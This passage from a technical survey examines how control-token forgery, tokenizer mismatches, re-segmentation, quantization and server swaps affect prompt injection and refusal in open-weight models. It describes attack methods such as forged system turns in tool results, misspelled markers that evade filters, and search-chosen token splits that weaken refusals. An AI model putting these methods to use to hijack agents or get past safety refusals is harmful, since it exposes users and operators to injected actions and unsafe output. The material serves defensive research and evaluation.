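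Zhan and colleagues also tested a forgery made only of the tool markers that split_special_tokens leaves intact. On InjecAgent's harmful actions, its success rate was 18 to 51 points lower than that of the forged system turn. But the control tokens still contributed 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have such markers, so attackers benefit from the setting's failure to split them.

### Why other experiments found smaller effects

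In an earlier study, *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with the markers split into single characters. The probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent, and they concluded that the attack relies on tag-like text rather than on control tokens.

Zhan and colleagues attributed this result to the way it was measured. Deng and colleagues had kept only cases in which the forged template succeeded and a plain injection failed, and in those cases the probability was so close to 100 percent that it could hardly fall. When Zhan and colleagues measured their own Qwen3-8B cases the same way, splitting the markers into characters lowered the probability from 99.998 to 99.860 percent. On Llama, it fell from 95.52 to 55.72 percent. When they instead counted how often Qwen3-8B called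 the attacker's tool, splitting the markers lowered that rate by 54 percentage points.

Their version of the probability measurement supplies the opening of a tool call and then checks which tool the model would name. This is another weakness that may matter here, because the test can't detect resistance in a model that would have made no call at all.

Yang and colleagues' results seem harder to reconcile with the large gaps. They gave five models text to classify or answer questions about, 296 items in all, with an instruction injected into it, and counted how often the models obeyed that instruction. The instruction came with no marker, after a forged turn whose markers were tokenized as ordinary text, or after the same turn with real control tokens. They repeated the test with a system message that also told the model to treat the user's message as data. The table gives this attack success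 rate in percent.

| Model | Task only: no marker | Task only: text | Task only: control tokens | With warning: no marker | With warning: text | With warning: control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
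| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

When the system message only stated the task, making the injected text look like a turn boundary raised the attack's success rate by 30.4 points on average, and the control tokens raised it by another 7.1. Nearly all of that 7.1-point increase came from Ministral. With a differently worded injection, the control tokens lowered the success rate by 1.2 points on average.

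The reason is again that the success rate had little room to rise. The injected text was in the user's own message, where a model expects instructions, and four of the five models obeyed most of the unmarked injections. With text markers, the success rate on those four was already at least 98 percent.

Control tokens contribute more with the warning in place, averaging 26.5 points over the five models and reaching 48.3 for Llama and 75.7 for Ministral. Llama's figure is close to the 50 to 58 points that Zhan and colleagues measured on the same model with text in a tool result. The two studies indicate that control tokens matter most when something makes the model less likely to follow the text around them, such as a warning or the text's place in a tool result. They add little when the model would follow the text anyway, as GPT-OSS-20B does, or when the warning alone stops nearly all attacks,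 as it does for Gemma.

Forged tool results showed the same pattern. On Qwen3.8-27B with the warning, they succeeded in 53.4 percent of cases with control tokens and in 0.7 percent without them.

Attacks that work through text alone remain possible even with a safe tokenizer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested imitation markers on commercial models, assuming that those models' tokenizers never turn message text into control tokens. The two audits show that this assumption fails for open-weight models under default settings. The paper compares how often each model carried out malicious AgentDojo tasks when the user requested them and when a fake user turn in a tool result did. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8 percent of the tasks when the request came from the user and 47.8 percent when it came from the tool result. The figures for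 Claude Opus 5 were 28.6 and 29.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest drop, from 34.8 to 22.0 percent.

These tests let the attacker put any characters in the tool result, but some real tools would filter or escape certain characters. Still, they show that current models often accept a convincing imitation of the user even when it contains no control tokens. Preventing injected text from becoming control tokens should reduce successful attacks on some models, but the text can still be harmful.

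### Defences that change the tokens

The most direct defence encodes messages with a tokenizer that cannot produce control tokens. Yang and colleagues call their version nameless tokenization. It uses the modified encoder described earlier, a copy of the tokenizer with its added-token table emptied. They render the template with placeholders instead of messages, find the control-token markers in the result and write the markers' ids directly into the prompt. The copy encodes all other text, including the messages.

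An attacker's text therefore never reaches a component that can convert a marker into a control token. The defence needs no list of forbidden strings, and the model still receives every character of the message.

Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and found cases in which a simple implementation fails. The ids of five tool markers in Moonshot's Kimi-K2 are in the main vocabulary, so emptying the added-token table does not rule them out. For such tokenizers, the encoder has to search for a split of the text that avoids those ids. Another shortcut is to call the subword stage directly, but this skips the preparatory steps before it, so it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for an emoji. A developer who tests only with markers would miss these errors, because the result looks correct on the plain characters of a typical marker.

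The correct encoder produced the standard tokens for ordinary tool outputs, 545 from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent. Across 57 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, models completed 69.0 percent with the defence and 64.9 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

llama.cpp approaches the problem through its template engine. As the template runs, the engine flags every piece of text that came from a message, and it returns the prompt as a list of pieces. A server can then look for markers only in the pieces that the template wrote. But the program that calls the engine has to turn the marking on, and the server has to act on the flags. If it joins the pieces into one string before tokenizing them, the protection disappears without an error.

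The engine keeps pieces of text separate when a template concatenates them. But if the template merges them with an operation such as a join, the engine flags the result as input only if every piece was input. A template that merges a user's text with its own this way would therefore make the engine treat the user's text as trusted.

The server could also make the opposite error and treat a template's own marker as ordinary text. Some templates build a marker from the role name in the message, such as "user", and the role name counts as input. Because of this error and the separate space tokens described earlier, input marking can alter the prompts of some models in everyday use. An operator would need to test it with each template.

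### Defences that change the text

Many applications filter messages before they reach the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues tested filters that delete the markers, replace them with a placeholder, or rewrite them in similar-looking characters. All three filters stopped all 16,415 variations from producing a control token, but they also alter the message. To measure how much this hurts performance, the researchers asked models to copy, inspect or edit text that contained markers, such as a chat system's log.

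The table gives attack success rates with the task-only system message, and the share of these 200 copying and editing tasks that the models got right. All figures are percentages averaged over the models, but those for forged tool results cover only the two models whose templates have a tool role.

| Defence | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Correct on text with markers |
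|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 8.5 |
| Delete markers | 74.6 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| Placeholder | 77.8 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 23.0 |
| Similar characters | 94.7 | 59.7 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8 | 68.0 | 7.4 | 59.9 |

The undefended models did badly on text with markers because copying a marker can produce the token that ends the model's own turn. Nameless tokenization avoids this, while the filters remove or disguise the text that the task is about. The loss hardly matters for an assistant that classifies product reviews, but a coding assistant that works on chat software is much more likely to encounter text with markers. In ordinary tasks without attacks, accuracy stayed between 88.6 and 89.1 percent under every defence.

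Deleting the markers reduced forged user turns the most, because it removes the markers' text as well as the control tokens. But an attacker can misspell the markers so that the filter doesn't recognise them. Misspelled markers succeeded in 93.0 percent of cases under every defence in the table.

Every defence also made forged system turns more successful. On Llama, their success rate rose from 25.7 percent with control tokens to 90.9 percent under nameless tokenization. Yang and colleagues point out that without the control token, the forged text stays inside the user's turn, where the model may be more willing to follow it. A defence can therefore guarantee that a message produces no control tokens and still make attacks more successful.

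HTML escaping offers similar accidental protection. Handlebars is a template language that developers can use for prompts in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications. Double braces insert a value with HTML's special characters escaped, and triple braces insert it unchanged. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, examined which role markers survive the escaping. Escaping rewrites angle brackets, so no markers of ChatML, Llama 3 or XML-style formats survive. Llama 2's format also uses square brackets, so a third of its markers survive. Markdown headings and speaker labels that end in a colon pass through unchanged.

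Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four commercial models. The difference was clearest with GPT-4o mini. When the attacker wanted the model to abandon its task, escaping cut the success rate of Llama 3 markers from 56 to 12 percent and that of XML-style markers from 94 to 75 percent. Speaker labels succeeded every time, with or without escaping. Most injections succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini in either case, and none succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5.

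The test covered only 16 scenarios, so the figures for single formats are rough, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The markers reached these models only as ordinary text. Rashidi expects escaping to make a larger difference on a local server that converts markers into control tokens. Other template engines escape different characters or none at all, so a developer who moves a prompt out of Handlebars may lose an unplanned protection.

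Attackers can also adapt to a defence at the tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues searched for alternative spellings, and the best ones for harmful actions had success rates within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate without the defence.

### Defences inside the model

Training can teach a model to separate instructions from data more reliably. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained with ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the network. No attack succeeded in more than 0.3 percent of cases, but the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for a version without ASIDE.

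Training against particular attacks may also fail to protect against others. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to recognise tool results that imitate the content of a user's messages. The model learned to identify the sender correctly in new examples of this kind, but still misidentified it when given imitation markers in Qwen's own format. Training on imitation markers gave no protection against imitated content.

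They also developed a detector that relies on information the server always has about which message each piece of text came from. A small classifier estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model is treating a piece of text as a tool result. If the model appears to treat part of a tool result as a user's message, the detector raises an alarm. The researchers trained the classifier on conversations made of random tokens, and it still separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly in their tests. The detector needs access to the model's internal activity, which operators of open-weight models have, and it misses injections that persuade the model without imitating another role.

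## Does it matter if the same text is cut into different tokens?

The same ordinary word can reach a model as different tokens, just as a control marker can. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normally receives "river" as one token, but its vocabulary also contains "riv" and "er", which together decode to the same text.

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) defines the valid segmentations of a text *x* as all the sequences of tokens from the vocabulary *V* that spell out *x* when joined together: *T*(*x*) = {(*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ) : *t*ᵢ ∈ *V*, *t*₁*t*₂…*t*ₖ = *x*}. The number of valid segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the canonical segmentation, and the model is trained almost entirely on it. The depth of any other segmentation is the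 number of tokens it has beyond the canonical one, so splitting the single token "river" into "riv" and "er" gives a depth of 1.

*Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes the stages by which a typical tokenizer produces the canonical segmentation. The tokenizer may first normalise the characters, for example by turning a letter and a separate accent into a single accented letter. A splitting rule then divides the text into short pieces such as words, numbers and punctuation. Within each piece, the tokenizer merges neighbouring fragments in a fixed order. Two programs that differ at any of these stages can give the model different tokens for the same message.

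### How much a model still understands

Models cope with unfamiliar segmentations better than their training would suggest. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on questions from 20 benchmarks, with the canonical tokens split further at random or with every character as its own token. The table shows the percentage of its normal performance that each model kept.

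| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The effect varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a set of difficult school science questions, random segmentation lowered Qwen's score only from 86.4 to 84.6 percent, but OLMo's from 77.0 to 39.6. A different segmentation can also improve accuracy. Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent when the researchers grouped digits in threes from the right instead of from the left.

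This robustness develops gradually. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its initial training. In most layers, the internal representations of the same prompt cut into different tokens moved closer together but never became identical. Models that have had only this initial training still answer prompts split into single characters with misspelled nonsense. Zheng and colleagues traced the improvement to instruction tuning, which teaches the model to write its answer as a separate turn. They suggest that models read odd segmentations as misspelled text. A model without instruction tuning continues in the same style, while a tuned one answers normally.

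### What happens to refusals

Wolf and colleagues tested whether refusals also survive. They gave OLMo-2-7B 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and changed only how each request was split into tokens, keeping its text and the template's tokens the same. Some splits were random, and an automated search chose others to elicit an unsafe answer. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful content, judged the answers.

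The researchers also used two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. One distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and its signal is closely tied to refusal. The other sorts harmful requests into six topics. Both were trained only on canonical prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Segmentation | Unsafe answers | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
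|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Random | 22.8 | 60.3 | 57.1 |
| Chosen by search | 40.0 | 31.7 | 58.7 |

The random segmentations behind the 22.8 percent added 21 to 40 tokens to a request. For the probes, the researchers matched the depth of each random segmentation to the depth of the segmentation the search had found. The search also raised unsafe answers on two smaller models, from 1.0 to 32.0 percent on Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.0 to 38.5 percent on Gemma 3 4B. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck had already found in 2025 that safety training is sensitive to segmentation.

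These rates are probably too high. One person read 56 answers from an earlier round of the experiment that Llama Guard had labeled unsafe, and found that only 39 gave harmful help. A second judging model gave lower rates in every comparison. But OLMo gave no unsafe answers with canonical tokens, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

By a rough comparison, the refusals of OLMo, the model in the refusal experiment, held up about as well as its other abilities under random segmentation. It avoided unsafe answers in 77.2 percent of attempts and kept 73.1 percent of its benchmark performance. Random segmentation also lowered the accuracy of both probes, which is consistent with this comparison. Measuring OLMo's refusals against Qwen's 93.4 percent would make refusals look far more fragile than capabilities, but that figure comes from a different model.

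The segmentations chosen by the search provide better evidence that resegmenting a request can weaken the model's representation of refusal without weakening its representation of the topic. Compared with random segmentations of the same depth, they lowered the refusal probe's accuracy by another 28.6 percentage points but did not lower the topic probe's accuracy. The topic probe still beat the 35 percent accuracy of always guessing the most common topic, so the model still represented much of what the request was about.

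Wolf and colleagues then took the 80 requests that had produced unsafe answers and added the refusal signal to OLMo's internal activity. OLMo refused 78.7 percent of them. A random signal of the same strength had no such effect. OLMo could therefore still refuse, but the requests had not triggered a refusal when they were split into unusual tokens.

A likely explanation is that the model is trained far more on interpreting fragments than on refusing fragmented requests. Rare words, names and typing errors appear in ordinary training text as strings of fragments, and earlier research found that a model's first layers assemble such fragments into something close to the whole word. Safety training uses a much narrower set of examples, nearly all with canonical tokenization. In the study, random spelling mistakes in harmful requests had a similar effect, raising OLMo's unsafe answers from 0 to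 19.5 percent even with the standard tokenizer.

### Small changes and further training

An accidental mismatch usually changes only a few tokens, so it matters how many change. Wolf and colleagues tried 526 single splits in twenty harmless sentences and measured how well OLMo's base model, the version before instruction tuning, predicted a fixed continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10 percent less likely, and 39.2 percent of the splits made it more likely. The largest effect came from splitting "river" in a sentence about a canyon, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. One or two splits lowered the refusal probe's accuracy only from 100 to 98.7 percent.

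Further training can make a model more or less sensitive to re-segmentation. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised the search's success rate against OLMo from 40.0 to 50.0 percent. Training the model to behave the same way on re-segmented prompts as on canonical ones reduced the rate to 2.0 percent when the training included harmful requests, but only to 31.5 percent when it used harmless prompts alone. The training that included harmful requests also lowered OLMo's scores on three benchmarks by 3.3 to 4.6 percentage points, and the smaller models lost over 20 points on one that measures how well they follow instructions.

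An attacker can choose the segmentation directly only by submitting token ids instead of text. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and so can users of a server that accepts ids. An operator who moves from a text-only interface to one that also accepts ids gives users a new way to weaken refusals. The server could restore the canonical segmentation by decoding the ids and tokenizing the text again. But if an application had deliberately split a marker into ordinary tokens, this would turn the marker back into a control token.

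### When two versions of a tokenizer disagree

Most documented mismatches come from the splitting rule. Hugging Face's transformers library has offered a fast and a slow version of many tokenizers. A user showed in *use_fast=False tokenizer broken* that the two versions for Mistral Nemo, an open model from 2024, split the same text differently. The fast version turned a string of four words, each preceded by a full stop, into four tokens. The slow version still had an old splitting rule and produced eleven, dividing ".wizards" into ".", "w" and "izards". The user had picked a string that exposes the difference, so ordinary prose would probably change much less.

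Mistral had warned users about such problems. pandora-s, in *[AUTO] CVST Tokenizer Badger*, added a notice to a model's page recommending Mistral's own library, because the company had not tested the transformers version. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* later corrected the splitting rule for Mistral Small 3.1. According to Mistral AI, the error affected less than 1 percent of tokens, or about one token in a request of 100. Single splits barely affected the refusal probe, so an error of similar size seems unlikely to change refusals much.

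Some developers had already fine-tuned the model with the faulty tokenizer, so for their versions the correction is a swap. The library now warns about the error, but one user complained of seeing the warning thousands of times while using a Llama 3 tokenizer. Operators who often see false warnings may overlook a real one.

Conversion to GGUF can lose the splitting rule. In 2024, smcleod pointed out in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?* that this had happened to many Llama 3 files. llama.cpp loaded them with a default rule and warned that output quality would suffer. Another llama.cpp update that year, *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens*, corrected how Gemma's text was split, including HTML tags and runs of spaces. Users had to convert the model again, so those who updated the server but kept an old file still got the old segmentation.

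Faster tokenizers can also cut text differently. Zhang and Cao compared Gigatoken, a fast implementation, with Hugging Face's by encoding 3.8 billion web documents with eleven tokenizers. The tokens differed in only 558 of 41.8 billion comparisons. Nearly all the differences involved rare characters that the programs treated differently because Gigatoken used a newer version of Unicode, the standard for encoding text. OpenAI's tiktoken has a more basic incompatibility with Qwen3. It does not normalise characters, so it cannot reproduce Qwen3's tokens for a letter whose accent is encoded as a separate character.

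fastokens, an optional tokenizer for SGLang, saves time by reusing tokens from earlier requests. It produced the wrong tokens for 78 of 279 requests that Zhang and Cao replayed in order, each time by splitting a run of spaces that the reference tokenizer keeps whole. The same text came out correctly in a freshly started process, so a test that encodes each text in isolation would miss the error.

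The doubled start token mentioned earlier doesn't change the words but shifts each one a position later. A user reported one for a Llama model in a Hugging Face discussion, and someone replied that it did not seem to affect quality much. In 2025, llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* fixed a mismatch between the server's settings and the chat template that could cause the same duplication.

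None of these reports includes a refusal test, so they don't show whether the mismatches affect safety. Tokenization did affect refusals in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), where a specially trained Qwen2.5-14B refused 88.8 percent of hazardous biology questions when the tokenizer kept an added marker whole and 97.3 percent when it split the marker into five pieces. Of the accidental mismatches, a GGUF file without its splitting rule is most worth testing, because the error can affect every request and llama.cpp warns only about quality.

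### Filters that read different tokens

Many applications run a safety filter, often a smaller model that classifies each message before the main model answers it. The filter usually has its own tokenizer, so it classifies a different sequence of tokens from the one the main model processes, even though both come from the same text.

Tokenizers often split the same text differently. *TokDrift* (2025) compared the vocabularies of 19 open models from eight families and described how their splitting rules differ. Llama 3 separates endings such as the "'s" in "it's", while CodeQwen 1.5 has no splitting step, which leaves underscores and long stretches of ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation) intact. An unusual spelling or layout may therefore break into unfamiliar fragments for the filter but remain easy for the main model to read, so the filter could pass a harmful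 request. Schulz and colleagues found in 2025 that text filters are also sensitive to how text is split.

Replacing either component changes which messages fall into this gap. Suppose an operator keeps the filter but switches to a main model that handles fragmented text better. The filter's score on its own test set stays the same, but the new model may understand some of the harmful requests that the filter already missed. To find them, the operator would have to test the filter and the model together.

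Using the same tokenizer for the filter and the main model would remove the difference in tokens, but the filter could still be worse at reading fragments. A separate filter has an advantage when a user submits token ids and the server decodes them into text for the filter. The filter then reads the request in its own canonical segmentation, however the user split it for the main model.

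## Does a model refuse as often on another inference server?

The experiments so far mostly changed one part of the prompt at a time. Moving to another server usually changes several at once, and the operator wants to know whether the model still refuses what it refused before. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) measured this directly in a March 2026 experiment on Ollama, vLLM and TGI (Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's server). Banterhearts is a project of Sahil Kadadekar, who describes it in *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints* as independent research.

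### Three models on three servers

The experiment used three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Ollama ran each one as a 4-bit and as an 8-bit GGUF file, while vLLM and TGI ran 16-bit weights in Hugging Face's format. Each model responded to the same 868 prompts in all four of these settings, using greedy decoding.

Of these prompts, 468 tested safety. They included 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and a jailbreak set of 120 harmful requests, 90 of them worded to overcome a refusal. Another 198 questions invited a stereotype and 50 invited a common misconception. The remaining 400 prompts were multiple-choice knowledge questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

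| Model | Measure | Ollama 4-bit | Ollama 8-bit | vLLM | TGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | overall safety score | 85.8 | 87.6 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| | AdvBench requests refused | 88.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| | jailbreak set refused | 92.5 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | overall safety score | 80.3 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| | AdvBench requests refused | 54.0 | 49.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
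| | jailbreak set refused | 89.2 | 94.2 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | overall safety score | 81.8 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| | AdvBench requests refused | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| | jailbreak set refused | 63.3 | 71.7 | 57.5 | 45.8 |

Llama 3.2 1B scored 23 to 25 points lower on vLLM and TGI than on Ollama, and the other two models scored roughly 3 to 7 points lower. Refusal changed more than these overall scores show, because more than half of the safety prompts test something other than refusal. On vLLM and TGI, Llama 3.2 3B refused AdvBench requests 15 to 20 percentage points more often than on Ollama, but refused prompts in the jailbreak set 31 to 37 points less often.

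The 1B model answered 32 to 36 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly in every setting, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the change in its safety. The 3B model's knowledge score fell from about 65 percent on Ollama to 58 percent on the other servers, so switching servers affected more than its safety.

### What might explain the gap

The 1B model's gap is far too large to be chance, but the experiment can't show what caused it because the server, weight format, precision and chat template all changed together. Banterhearts names the template as the suspected cause but didn't test it separately.

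The answers suggest that precision was not the main cause. Answers from the 4-bit and 8-bit versions on Ollama had a word overlap of 67 percent, while those from the 8-bit version on Ollama and the 16-bit version on vLLM had an overlap of only 28 percent. Going from 8 to 16 bits normally changes a model less than going from 4 to 8, so if rounding were the only cause, the second overlap would have been higher than the first.

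Banterhearts ran each setting only once. In an earlier Banterhearts experiment with the same prompts, the 4-bit Ollama version of Llama 3.2 3B refused 47.0 percent of the AdvBench requests and 82.5 percent of the jailbreak set, compared with 54.0 and 89.2 percent in the later one. Differences of this size change the overall score by about 3 points, as much as the smallest gap between servers.

The grading is another weakness. A program searched each answer for about 15 typical refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as compliance. Like the phrase-based measure in the *ChatBug* experiment, this method can count a garbled answer as harmful. As a check, another language model also graded the answers to the harmful requests. The two sets of grades matched for 82 to 86 percent of the answers from Ollama but only 66 to 67 percent of those from vLLM and TGI.

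Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), corrects agreement rates for chance. Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Banterhearts reports values of 0.11 to 0.16. For 8-bit Ollama, the graders agreed on 86 percent of answers, but a kappa of 0.14 implies that they would have agreed on about 84 percent by chance. Some of the gap between servers may therefore reflect how the models worded their answers rather than whether they refused. Human grading of the answers that changed would settle this.

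### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Banterhearts compared every pair of settings for each model, for a total of 18 comparisons. After a correction for multiple testing, five were statistically significant, four of them for Llama 3.2 1B. The other 13 results do not show that those settings behave alike. A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the true rates were equal. With few enough prompts, even a large difference is unsurprising, so almost any two servers will show "no significant difference".

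Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the servers' refusal rates differ by at least a margin δ. The tester chooses δ beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and declares the servers equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −δ and +δ.

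Suppose that a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests on both servers, and the operator wants to show that the rates differ by less than 3 percentage points. If each server gets its own sample of prompts, the number needed per server is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

Here *p* is the refusal rate, 1.645 comes from the 5 percent level, and 1.282 gives the test an 80 percent chance of success when the servers are equal. With *p* = 0.9 and δ = 0.03, the test needs about 1,700 prompts per server. At a refusal rate of 63 percent, close to the 1B model's score on vLLM, it needs about 4,400, because rates nearer to 50 percent vary more from sample to sample.

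Banterhearts used the same 3-point margin with 468 safety prompts, and all 18 comparisons failed, but none could have passed with so few prompts. The confidence interval extends 1.645 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to each side of the observed difference, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of prompts. With 468 prompts, that is less than 3 points only if the score is above about 91.5 percent, and the highest score in the experiment was 87.6 percent. Even two settings with identical results would have failed, so the failures are not evidence of a difference. Banterhearts acknowledges the sample-size problem for vLLM and TGI, but still recommends treating the failures as a reason not to certify any pair of servers as interchangeable.

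A paired test would have made better use of the data. Both servers answered the same prompts, so only prompts whose outcomes differed between servers carry information about the difference. If about 4 percent of outcomes change, a paired test with a 3-point margin needs only about 410 prompts.

Zhan and colleagues ran into a similar limit in their prompt-injection experiments. They wanted to show that the extra tokens in their control condition had no effect, and set the equivalence margin at half the effect they were studying. The test established equivalence for six combinations of model and attack. For the other two, both on Qwen3-8B, the effect under study was small, which made the margin so narrow that 400 cases were too few to settle the question.

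### Servers that agree

vLLM and TGI used the same weights in Banterhearts' experiment, and their safety judgements agreed on 1,344 of 1,404 prompts, or 95.7 percent. vLLM gave 1,024 safe answers and TGI 1,016. A paired calculation from these counts puts the difference at 0.6 points, with a 90 percent interval from about −0.3 to 1.5. Over all three models together, the two servers would therefore have passed the 3-point test that they failed in the unpaired version. The calculation treats the three models' answers to the same prompt as independent, so the true interval is somewhat less certain.

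The two servers did not agree this closely on every task. Qwen2.5 refused 57.5 percent of the jailbreak set on vLLM but 45.8 percent on TGI, a difference of 14 prompts. It did better on TGI in the questions about stereotypes and misconceptions, which largely offset this difference overall. An operator who cares mainly about jailbreaks therefore can't infer from the 95.7 percent figure that the two servers are interchangeable for this model.

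Answers from Ollama and vLLM received the same judgement only about 72 percent of the time. By Banterhearts' counts, replacing 4-bit Ollama with vLLM turned about 270 safe answers into unsafe ones and about 120 unsafe answers into safe ones. Comparing overall rates would show only the net increase of about 150 unsafe answers.

Zhan and colleagues tested the server software more cleanly by comparing vLLM with Hugging Face's transformers library. Both programs received the same token ids, so differences in templates or tokenizers could not affect the result. For Llama, forged control tokens helped a prompt injection almost equally on both. The table gives the forged tokens' advantage in percentage points for the other three models.

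| Model | vLLM | transformers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.3 | 15.0 | 3.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 55.7 | 55.0 | 0.7 |

The advantage stayed positive for all four models, and the differences for the Qwen models were about as large as those between different samples of cases. The experiment measured injection, not refusal, but it supports the view that a server's code matters little when the weights and token ids stay the same. The large differences in Banterhearts' comparison appeared only when the weights or the token ids changed.

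### Why identical runs give different answers

A busy server often gives different answers to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. To save time, the server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the graphics card adds up long lists of numbers. The order affects the total because the card rounds after each step. With rounding to three digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away separately, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

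The resulting changes in the scores are tiny, but they matter when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, for instance when one begins a refusal and the other begins an answer. If the choice flips, the model generates every later token from a different beginning.

Across identical greedy runs on vLLM, Zhan and colleagues found that 0.8 to 23.7 percent of individual outcomes flipped. The share was highest where the attack succeeded about half the time. Most flips cancelled out, so identical prompts run twice in one experiment differed in success rate by at most 1.4 points. For *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested refusals by running seven models on 472 harmful requests, then repeating the runs four times with the requests in a different order. The rate of harmful answers never changed by more than 2.75 points. On a test of that size, batching alone can thus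 change the rate by nearly as much as a 3-point margin allows.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) suggests that flips from refusal to compliance are rarer in small models without step-by-step reasoning. In a first experiment on three models, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51 percent of the safety labels and 0.14 percent of the labels on knowledge questions. A manual review of 63 altered cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were grading errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent, which no longer suggests that refusals are especially fragile.

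In a larger experiment with 15 models, safety labels did not generally change more often than other labels. The rate for safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39 percent depending on the model, with 159 answers changing from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

vLLM offers a batch-invariant mode, which removes the influence of the batch on the calculation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed before. With standard vLLM, 22 of them changed again, and with the batch-invariant mode none did. An operator who compares two servers can use such a mode where it exists, or repeat each run several times to see how much the results vary without any swap.

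In Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), up to eight simultaneous users changed safety scores by at most 0.4 points. Ollama processed their requests one after another in that test, so this null result provides little evidence about batching. The report recommends scaling up the number of users freely, but that advice does not carry over to a server that processes requests together.

### Quantized weights

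Changing the server often changes the model's precision too, because a GGUF file for Ollama is usually quantized and a release for vLLM may not be. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that earlier audits disagree even about the direction of quantization's effect on refusal. In one of those audits, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) checked their automatic judge against human labels and found that no quantization method was consistently the safest.

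The most alarming figures come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In the table, names starting with Q are GGUF formats, and the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods common outside GGUF. The last column gives the largest change in either direction, as scored by a judge model.

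| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

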